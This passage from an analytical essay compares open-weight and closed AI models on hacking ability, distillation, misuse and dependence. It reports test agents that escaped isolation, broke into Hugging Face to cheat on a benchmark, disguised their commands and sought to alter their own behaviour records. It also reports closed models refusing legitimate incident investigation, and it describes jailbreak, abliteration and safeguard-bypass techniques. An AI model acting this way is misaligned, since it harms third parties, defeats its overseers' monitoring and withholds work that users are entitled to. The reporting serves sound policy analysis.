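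The models also attacked simulated company networks, including the 32-step one that UK AISI later used to test Kimi K3. On that network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the leading closed models for hacking.

Open models therefore seem to be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Import AI 465* (2026) that this fits a wider pattern in which open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. UK AISI was more cautious, because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test on and couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because the model lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

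The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times. An attacker who waits a few months for an open model may therefore pay less and face weaker safeguards.

UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months describes how long open models took to catch up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. The institute cautioned against applying the estimate to biology or any other field, because it tested only hacking. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warned that the estimate doesn't predict how quickly open models will match two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's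 GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.

### Why other estimates differ

The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a general index of ability. In May 2026, it estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was eight points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its other estimates, including later ones for particular skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model with earlier American ones, overall and in hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag from a general index published by the company Artificial Analysis.

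| Who measured | Published | What they measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2) | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability (GLM-5.2) | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 to 5 |
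| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, simulated network (GLM-5.2) | Nearly 7 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's figures suggest that open models trail closed ones by more in hacking than they do overall. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in hacking. The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement.

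One difference between estimates is whether the test questions are public. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more capable. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results may be an example. On a well-known public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test that CAISI wrote, which involved translating programs into other languages, they scored 42 and 78 respectively. The private test may just be harder, but a general index built mostly from public tests could easily understate the lag.

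The LessWrong analysis also describes an error in the other direction, which can make an open model look worse than it is. People who run private tests often send their questions to an outside company that hosts the model, so that the developer can't keep the questions, but a badly configured host can lower the model's scores. CAISI avoided this by downloading GLM-5.2, running it on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

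Hacking tests also differ in the skills they measure. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch's hacking index draws on about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a known flaw. Mythos Preview made a major advance in this skill. UK AISI's short tasks cover a broader range of skills, including some in which closed models may not be as far ahead.

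The estimates measure how long ago a closed model was as good as the open one, so they also leave out how far ahead the best closed model is now. In June 2026, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60. Nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach 60.

The gap can be large. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, on a test of building exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 76 per cent for the leading American models. According to CAISI, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. This result comes from a single benchmark, so it is less certain than the others.

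It is too early to say that the lag is disappearing. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, claimed in NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* that what took ten months now takes four and that the gap will soon disappear. He was comparing the top of UK AISI's old range with the bottom of its new one. Epoch's general estimate of the lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, and its October 2026 estimate for hacking is at the upper end of what UK AISI found in July. The evidence fits a lag of between three and seven months, depending on the skill and the test.

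### How distillation links the two kinds of model

The lag may be so short partly because open-weight developers train their models on the outputs of closed ones, a technique called distillation. If so, the lag depends partly on how closed developers sell access, since a model that only a few vetted partners can use is harder to copy than one with a public API.

American officials and companies made several accusations of this kind in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It counted more than 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million exchanges, at least 3.4 million of which involved Moonshot, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about such attempts in April. In June, researchers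 at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

The most prominent accusation came from Michael Kratsios in July. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He distinguished this from legitimate distillation, which he said plays a vital role in open innovation.

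Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios when NDTV reported his claim, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios about Graphistry's. The Chinese government had called earlier accusations by American companies groundless. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside the companies were also sceptical, citing the lack of evidence. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV argued, also without proof, that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 in April or May, before Fable had been available long enough to distil.

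The best public evidence is that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis showing that it does so in a significant share of its answers. This would be expected if Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude's answers, but K3 could also have picked it up in ordinary training, because the internet contains plenty of text that Claude wrote. This evidence can't show which Claude model the text came from, or how much of K3's ability is due to it. Anthropic's figures are more specific, but they are its own, and they predate K3's release by five months. It seems likely that some Chinese developers trained on Claude's answers, but the claim that K3 owes its abilities to Fable remains unproven.

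The Decoder suggests a reason K3 was so much weaker at hacking than on general tests. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced help with attacks, so a developer who distilled Claude would collect few answers on that subject. If this is right, the safeguards around a closed model also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities to open models. But Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distillation too, and CAISI found its GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, which counts against the hypothesis. Developers can also train for such abilities directly.

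### Using the interval for defence

UK AISI argues that the lag matters because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare before attackers can get similar abilities without safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called such periods "adaptation buffers" in 2025. The idea is similar to NTIA's "policymaking runway", except that the people who need to act are mainly those who maintain software, hospitals and power grids.

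Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the clearest example. After it gained early access to Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's engineers credit both the model and the better techniques they had developed for directing models and filtering their results. An organisation without such engineers would presumably need longer to get the same benefit.

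Users remain at risk until they install a fix. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after it ships the fix, partly to protect people who are slow to update. But Firefox's code is public, so attackers can sometimes see a fix before users receive it and work out the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A burst of fixes like Mozilla's could therefore give attackers with an open model a long list of flaws to exploit, unless the updates reach users quickly.

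Open-weight developers can extend the interval by publishing later. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during this time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai took this precaution under no apparent obligation, but two weeks is short compared with the months Mozilla allows for updates.

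### When the lag is long enough

The argument for coexistence depends on one of two things being true for each dangerous ability: either open models lag closed ones by longer than defenders need to prepare, or the open-weight model has a safeguard that still works after download. If neither is true, attackers will have the ability while their targets are still unprotected.

This exposed period is the time defence takes minus the lag. The table uses lags of four and seven months, the ends of UK AISI's range. The defence times are invented for illustration.

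| Threat | Time defence takes | With a 4-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a browser that updates itself | 3 months | 1 month to spare | 4 months to spare |
| Flaw in hospital equipment that staff update by hand | 12 months | Exposed for 8 months | Exposed for 5 months |
| Virus that needs a new vaccine | 36 months | Exposed for 32 months | Exposed for 29 months |

A lag of either four or seven months is long enough for the browser, since its developer might spend a month finding the flaw, a month fixing it and a month getting the update to nearly everyone. For the hospital, the difference between the two lags matters a great deal, and so would faster updates or a delay in publishing the open model.

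The difference hardly matters for the virus. A delay like Z.ai's would shorten the exposed period from 32 months to 31 and a half. Even a two-year lag would leave months of exposure, and two years may be far too optimistic, since nobody has measured the lag for biological weapons. Defenders could start some work earlier, such as stockpiling masks or monitoring sewage for new viruses, but they can't finish a defence against a particular virus until they know which one to expect. Coexistence would therefore have to rely on the second half of the condition, perhaps by filtering the training data so that the open model never learns the dangerous biology.

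The calculation also leaves out factors that would shorten the interval in practice. The interval starts when defenders get access to the closed model, which may be some time after its developer discovers the ability. Defenders don't all finish at the same time. A browser may be safe for nearly everyone after three months while a few million people still use an old version. Each jump in ability starts a new interval, so defenders still dealing with the last one will begin late.

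The blogger jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak did a lot of good by giving organisations access to closed models to find and fix flaws. But jyn thinks defenders have already lost this head start, because GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 with public weights, lets people run attacks continuously with almost no human involvement. Epoch's estimate suggests that this goes too far. If GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in hacking, defenders with the best closed models still have an advantage, except in what GLM-5.3 can already do.

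### The problem of the least guarded model

For deliberate misuse, the risk depends on the least guarded model that has the ability. If ten models can help someone write a program that locks up a hospital's files, and nine of them refuse, anyone who wants the program enough will use the tenth. If that model is open-weight, people can remove any safeguards it has, so the filters around Claude or ChatGPT will prevent very little misuse of abilities that open models already have. This is a serious problem for the argument that having both kinds of model is safer than having only closed ones.

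CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 support the objection. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI tested the model with its refusals in place, so someone who removed them would get even more help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the model's safeguards as far behind those of the leading closed models.

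People who defend coexistence can accept all this and still point out that safeguards on closed models control the risk until the least guarded model acquires the same ability, and that defenders can use that time to prepare. This argument is strong for hacking, where defenders can fix many flaws within months, but weak for a biological attack, which an attacker can postpone until a suitable open model appears.

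Safeguards on popular closed models may also stop people who act on impulse and wouldn't look for another model. Running the best open models at home takes expensive hardware, and Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by up to a year. But an attacker doesn't need to own the hardware, since hosting companies sell access to open models cheaply. The argument for these safeguards is therefore stronger for casual abuse than for planned attacks.

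Another approach is to ensure that no open model has the most dangerous abilities. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends that governments evaluate and control specific high-risk capabilities instead of whole models. If every capable open-weight model lacked the knowledge needed for biological weapons, the least guarded one would lack it too, which would answer the objection directly. But the approach requires every developer of a capable model to take part, including those in countries with different rules, and a single exception could defeat it.

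The objection also applies to a world with only closed models, though less strongly. Attackers would look for the closed provider with the weakest filters or try to steal a model's weights, but a closed provider can strengthen its filters after an attack. The objection is therefore a good reason to prefer closed models for an ability that defenders can't prepare for in time. It is a much weaker reason for one country to ban its own open models, because attackers could still download equally capable ones from elsewhere.

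## The Hugging Face breach and the case for open weights in defence

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. OpenAI had set the agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks, and had tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI, they got online anyway and looked for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), citing METR's investigation, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

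Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that the models were its own, and told the public the next day (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). By then, people were citing the breach as an argument for open weights, because closed models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate and it had used an open-weight model instead.

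### How Hugging Face investigated

Hugging Face already used language models to sort real signs of trouble from routine security alerts, and this system flagged the intrusion, though it could have done so sooner. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, nobody had given the separate alerts a high enough priority, so staff did not connect them during the attack. Once they did, they cut off the intruder's access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed passwords and keys.

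The team then had to work out what the intruder had done from logs of more than 17,000 actions, in which the agents had disguised many of their commands. They first sent this material to closed models through public APIs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the models' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The disclosure did not name the models. According to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), the company's second report identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

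The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Z.ai had released the model on 16 June, about three weeks before the attack began. According to noze, the team used a quantised version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The file's name indicates that it came from Nvidia. Anyone may make and share such a version of an open-weight model, so Hugging Face didn't have to compress GLM-5.2 itself during the emergency.

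Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the second report, appeared on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) quotes its main results in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the disguised commands, and the team sorted about 17,600 actions into some 6,280 groups. The analysis also produced a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible because nobody could have read so many disguised commands quickly by hand.

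EconoTimes points out that Hugging Face brought in GLM-5.2 after the security team had contained the intrusion, so the model did not stop the attack. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, presented it as helping to resolve the crisis. The model's work was still urgent, because a company that doesn't know which passwords an intruder copied can't be sure it has locked the intruder out.

### What the case supports

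Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, because a hosted model may refuse to help and because the attacker's data, including any stolen passwords, can then stay on those machines. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, written for incident responders, similarly warns them not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

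This is good evidence for the July letter's claim that defenders need capable open models, and better than any the signatories offered. Hugging Face has an interest in open models because its business depends on them. But it described a specific failure that Anthropic could have disputed, and it added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The incident is weaker support for Huang's demand for open models at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this investigation even though it was months behind the best closed models in hacking. Analysing a past attack may be easier than finding unknown flaws, the task where Mythos Preview helped Mozilla so much. Hugging Face also had the hardware to run a large model and engineers who knew how. A hospital without these would have gained little from the same weights.

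The breach also weakens the assumption that a model is under control as long as its weights stay with the developer. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker had tricked a hosted model or was using an unrestricted open-weight one. The agents ran on closed models inside OpenAI, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI could have monitored every step they took, but it did not connect them with the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. Keeping the weights closed did help afterwards because, according to Forlini, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It could not have done this if outsiders had downloaded the weights.

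Other developers had the same problem. TechTrenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* lists disclosures by Anthropic on 30 July, OpenAI again on 4 August, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September. Each concerned models that had reached the open internet or real companies' systems. All of these accidents happened during tests of what a model could do, so the mandatory testing that Amodei wants would need rules about how developers isolate the models they test.

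None of this shows that openness favours defence overall. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would work on attack code, and CAISI's tests suggest that it would do so just as readily for other people. In July the attackers happened to use closed models, so Hugging Face benefited from an open model without being harmed by one. Judging the overall balance would also require counting the attacks that people carry out with GLM-5.2 and similar models, which is difficult.

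### Trusted access as another remedy

Defenders could also have used a closed model with fewer restrictions, through a trusted access programme for vetted users. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave major software companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The Record reported that, after the breach, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into a trusted access programme that let it use OpenAI's best models without the restrictive filters.

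This has a clear advantage over publishing weights, because defenders get the most capable model available and attackers do not. If Hugging Face had joined such a programme in June, it might never have needed GLM-5.2. But even Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, joined only after the attack. Most organisations that suffer an attack will be less well known, and none of them will want to spend the first day applying for access.

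Willison wrote that the incident made "the strongest case yet" that unequal access to models hurts software security. His complaint applies to trusted access as well as ordinary refusals, since the developer decides whom to trust. Developers could reduce the problem by approving incident-response firms in advance. Smaller organisations often hire these firms after an attack, so many victims would benefit without having to apply themselves.

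Confidentiality is harder to solve, because a vetted user of a hosted model still sends evidence to the company that hosts it. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it. This might have helped OpenAI recognise its agents sooner, but few victims would choose to depend on a possible culprit for their investigation.

| What a defender may want | Public version of a closed model | Trusted access to a closed model | Open-weight model on own machines |
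|---|---|---|---|
| Help with real attack code | Often refused | Yes, for approved users | Usually, and the user can remove refusals |
| Evidence that stays in-house | No | Not if the developer hosts the model | Yes |
| Use without prior vetting | Yes | No | Yes |
| The most capable model | Sometimes | Yes | No, usually some months behind |
| No need for expensive hardware | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same help kept from attackers | Partly | Mostly | No |

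The two remedies complement each other. A defender could use a closed model under trusted access to find flaws in its own software before an attack, when there is time to get approval and little confidential evidence to protect. It could also keep an open-weight model ready to investigate any attack that follows. This is a more concrete reason to want both kinds than anyone gave in July. The arrangement depends on an open model that is good enough to investigate attacks but adds little to what attackers can already do, and nobody has shown that such a model will remain possible as abilities improve.

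### What attackers have used

Documented cases of deliberate misuse involve closed models at least as often as open ones. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* cites a 2024 Microsoft report that Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence unit, had used commercial language models to research satellite communications and radar and to help with simple programming. These uses were modest, and a search engine would have helped with some of them.

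More serious evidence comes from interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in summer 2025 and early 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, they said the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 for help with explosives, captured weapons and tactics, and to study failed attacks. The same article reports that the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code, a closed product, to write guidance software for a rocket. Neither group is known to have used AI for an attack on the catastrophic scale that AI companies warn about. The former members' accounts are hard to check, although they have little obvious reason to credit a chatbot with their own skill.

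The best-documented harm from open-weight models is still sexual imagery, such as the images of child abuse that Thiel and colleagues traced to Stable Diffusion. Evidence about terrorism is much thinner. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make and published its results in October 2026. It found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

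The same tests show how easily someone could. As their developers released them, open and closed models had similar safety scores, and three in five models failed. Every "abliterated" model, meaning one with its refusals stripped out, failed. Abliteration cut the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from 97 out of 100 to about 3. An earlier round of tests, published in July, covered 27 models. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* reports that calling a request "research", without changing its technical content, raised models' compliance rate from 17 to 42 per cent. This required no fine-tuning and also works through an API.

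Tech Against Terrorism measured whether a model gives people what they ask for, but did not test whether they could act on the answer. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that many of the expected threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The article offers this as reassurance, but it is less reassuring about open weights than about AI in general, because a small abliterated model is cheap and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits what the former Boko Haram members described.

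### Why counting incidents misleads

Misuse is easier to detect with closed models than with open-weight ones, so these cases don't show that closed models are more dangerous. The developer of a closed model can publish a report when it finds a spy or a criminal among its customers, but when someone misuses an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has a record. That misuse comes to light only if the person talks, the police seize the computer, or the results appear in public, as the images made with Stable Diffusion did.

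Suppose people misuse closed models 1,000 times in a year and open ones 1,000 times. If companies detect and report 30 per cent of the first group, and investigators discover 2 per cent of the second, the public record will contain 300 cases with closed models and 20 with open ones. Someone who read only the record would think closed models were 15 times as dangerous. These rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so the record can't be corrected for the difference in detection.

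Open-weight models also generally receive less scrutiny than those from the large laboratories, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Popularity further raises the laboratories' count of published cases, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will attract more criminals than a model few people have heard of. But closed developers choose what to disclose. According to TechTrenches, Google confirmed that Gemini had reached three companies during tests in May only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. The published cases may therefore be a small share even of those the companies know about.

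Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, said of broken open models that "it's just no one's noticed yet". He may be right, but there would also be no reports if there were nothing to notice. Even the number of altered models is uncertain. Stephen Casper, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the Harvard Gazette that a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 uncensored models (*Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising such models in late September. Neither figure shows how many people use the models or what they use them for.

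Interviews such as those with former Boko Haram members are a better way to compare open and closed models, since a fighter can describe using either kind equally easily. Police could also record which models they find on suspects' devices. Both methods reach only people who are caught or change sides, but neither depends on who runs the model.

### How a first major attack might happen

Because the record of past misuse is so incomplete, some researchers have tried to anticipate how future misuse could happen. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a Harvard Belfer Center study published on 15 October, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) imagine that an attack has already taken place and ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. They make nine falsifiable predictions. They define a major attack as an act of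 terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He thinks the safeguards available to a closed developer are very strong when combined. He estimates that fine-tuning an open model to remove its safeguards or strengthen its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most.

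The prediction is useful because it classifies models by how well their developers protect them, which puts a careless developer's closed model in the same category as an open model. But it will be hard to disprove, because if terrorists use a closed model in a major attack, almost everyone will say afterwards that its safeguards were poor.

Casper may also be too confident about the best closed models. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the US government's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported on 18 November, a month after the study appeared, that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. The plans included bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Both findings could be true, since developers may guard against biological weapons more carefully than against bombs, but a bomb can also kill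 more than 50 people.

He also expects an open-weight model to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open systems have stayed about six months behind closed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. If he is right, anyone will soon be able to download a model with similar abilities, and the next company to suffer such an attack may have no developer to contact.

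### Research that needed the weights

Defenders also benefit indirectly from open weights, because some research on how safeguards fail is impossible through an API. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined the intermediate numbers computed inside 13 open chat models. In each, they found one pattern that largely controlled whether the model refused. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This explained why refusal training is so fragile, which outsiders could not have learned from the models' answers alone.

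In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the weights of small open models to calculate strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, which showed that keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself protect it from attacks developed on other models. The researchers told the companies about the attacks before publishing.

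Both findings helped attackers too. Abliteration locates and cancels the patterns that a model uses to recognise harmful requests, so research into why safeguards are weak also produced an easy way to remove them. The research was probably still worth doing, since developers who know that refusals are fragile can look for stronger safeguards, as in the work on filtered training data. But the comparison should include both the benefits and the harms of this research.

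These studies used fairly small models, so they support publishing some weights but do not show that researchers need the weights of the most dangerous models. However, some behaviour may appear only in very capable systems. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that they found at least a fifth of the agents had shown an interest in altering the records of their own behaviour. No outside researcher can rerun the prototype to check that finding unless OpenAI agrees to switch it back on.

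## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the problem of dependence

Customers of a closed model also depend on other people to keep it available. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic took both offline for every customer. The US government had forbidden the company to let foreigners use either model. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

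### The order of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for the public, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive security work.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that a US official later confirmed came from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

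The department had used export controls, which normally require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad. Here, Anthropic needed permission before any foreign national could use the models. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland call this the government's most significant intervention to date in an AI company's operations, and report that it raised doubts about whether this use of export controls is lawful.

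CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the department did not order a general shutdown. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. Its other models stayed available.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and it also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that many weaker ones could identify the flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

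If that is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, and the order would have failed NTIA's test of marginal risk. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the finding down, and the government may have worried more about what else a bypass might unlock than about these particular flaws.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending the dispute. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future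 models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland.

### Why the same power is a safeguard and a hazard

The June withdrawal gives people who fear a dangerous model a good reason to prefer closed weights. The government sent a letter, and Anthropic cut off access for hundreds of millions of people. The government could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7 this way once people had copies on their own machines.

Haitham Mengad, who runs a start-up that makes AI tools for music, told Dawn that he first realised how much he relied on Fable when he lost it. Oren Michels of Barndoor AI said that a product which needs one particular frontier model becomes "a whole lot less reliable". The measure was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but it also took a tool away from customers who were trying to prevent them. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access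 for others, including those abroad.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would help customers a good deal by making withdrawals more predictable, but they would still have to stop using a model if the government blocked it.

An obvious precaution is to use more than one supplier. This protects customers well against a company's own decisions, such as Anthropic's retirement of two older Claude models that same month, but less well against a government's. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI's chief executive said the company would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved, because the government had asked it to. A customer who had left Anthropic for OpenAI's best model would therefore still have needed the administration's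 approval at first. Foreign customers are most at risk, since the June order was aimed at them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check the nationality of the people using their models.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this problem, but one that uses the model through an American host may not, because officials can send the host a letter too. Even a company with its own copy can't count on better open models being released later. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models at the level of Mythos risky, China will not want them to be open either.

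The dependence argument is therefore strongest as a case for keeping an open model in reserve. A company that normally uses Claude could switch to a downloaded model that is some months behind and run a slightly worse service until Claude returned. It would have to test the substitute beforehand, because instructions written for one model often work badly on another. This gives a company a reason to want both kinds of model, even if it would never choose the open one for everyday work.

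### Why people adopt open models

Some users worried about dependence long before June 2026. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort the posts into topics, then analysed a sample of 134 posts and 2,270 comments by hand.

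Members valued open models for their reliability and privacy, and for letting them experiment and avoid what they saw as censorship. They also wanted protection from platforms that change without warning. The effort of learning many separate software tools put people off, as did the better performance of closed models, for instance in languages other than English. Some members insisted that a model is open only if its developer publishes everything needed to rebuild it, but others were content with any release they could use.

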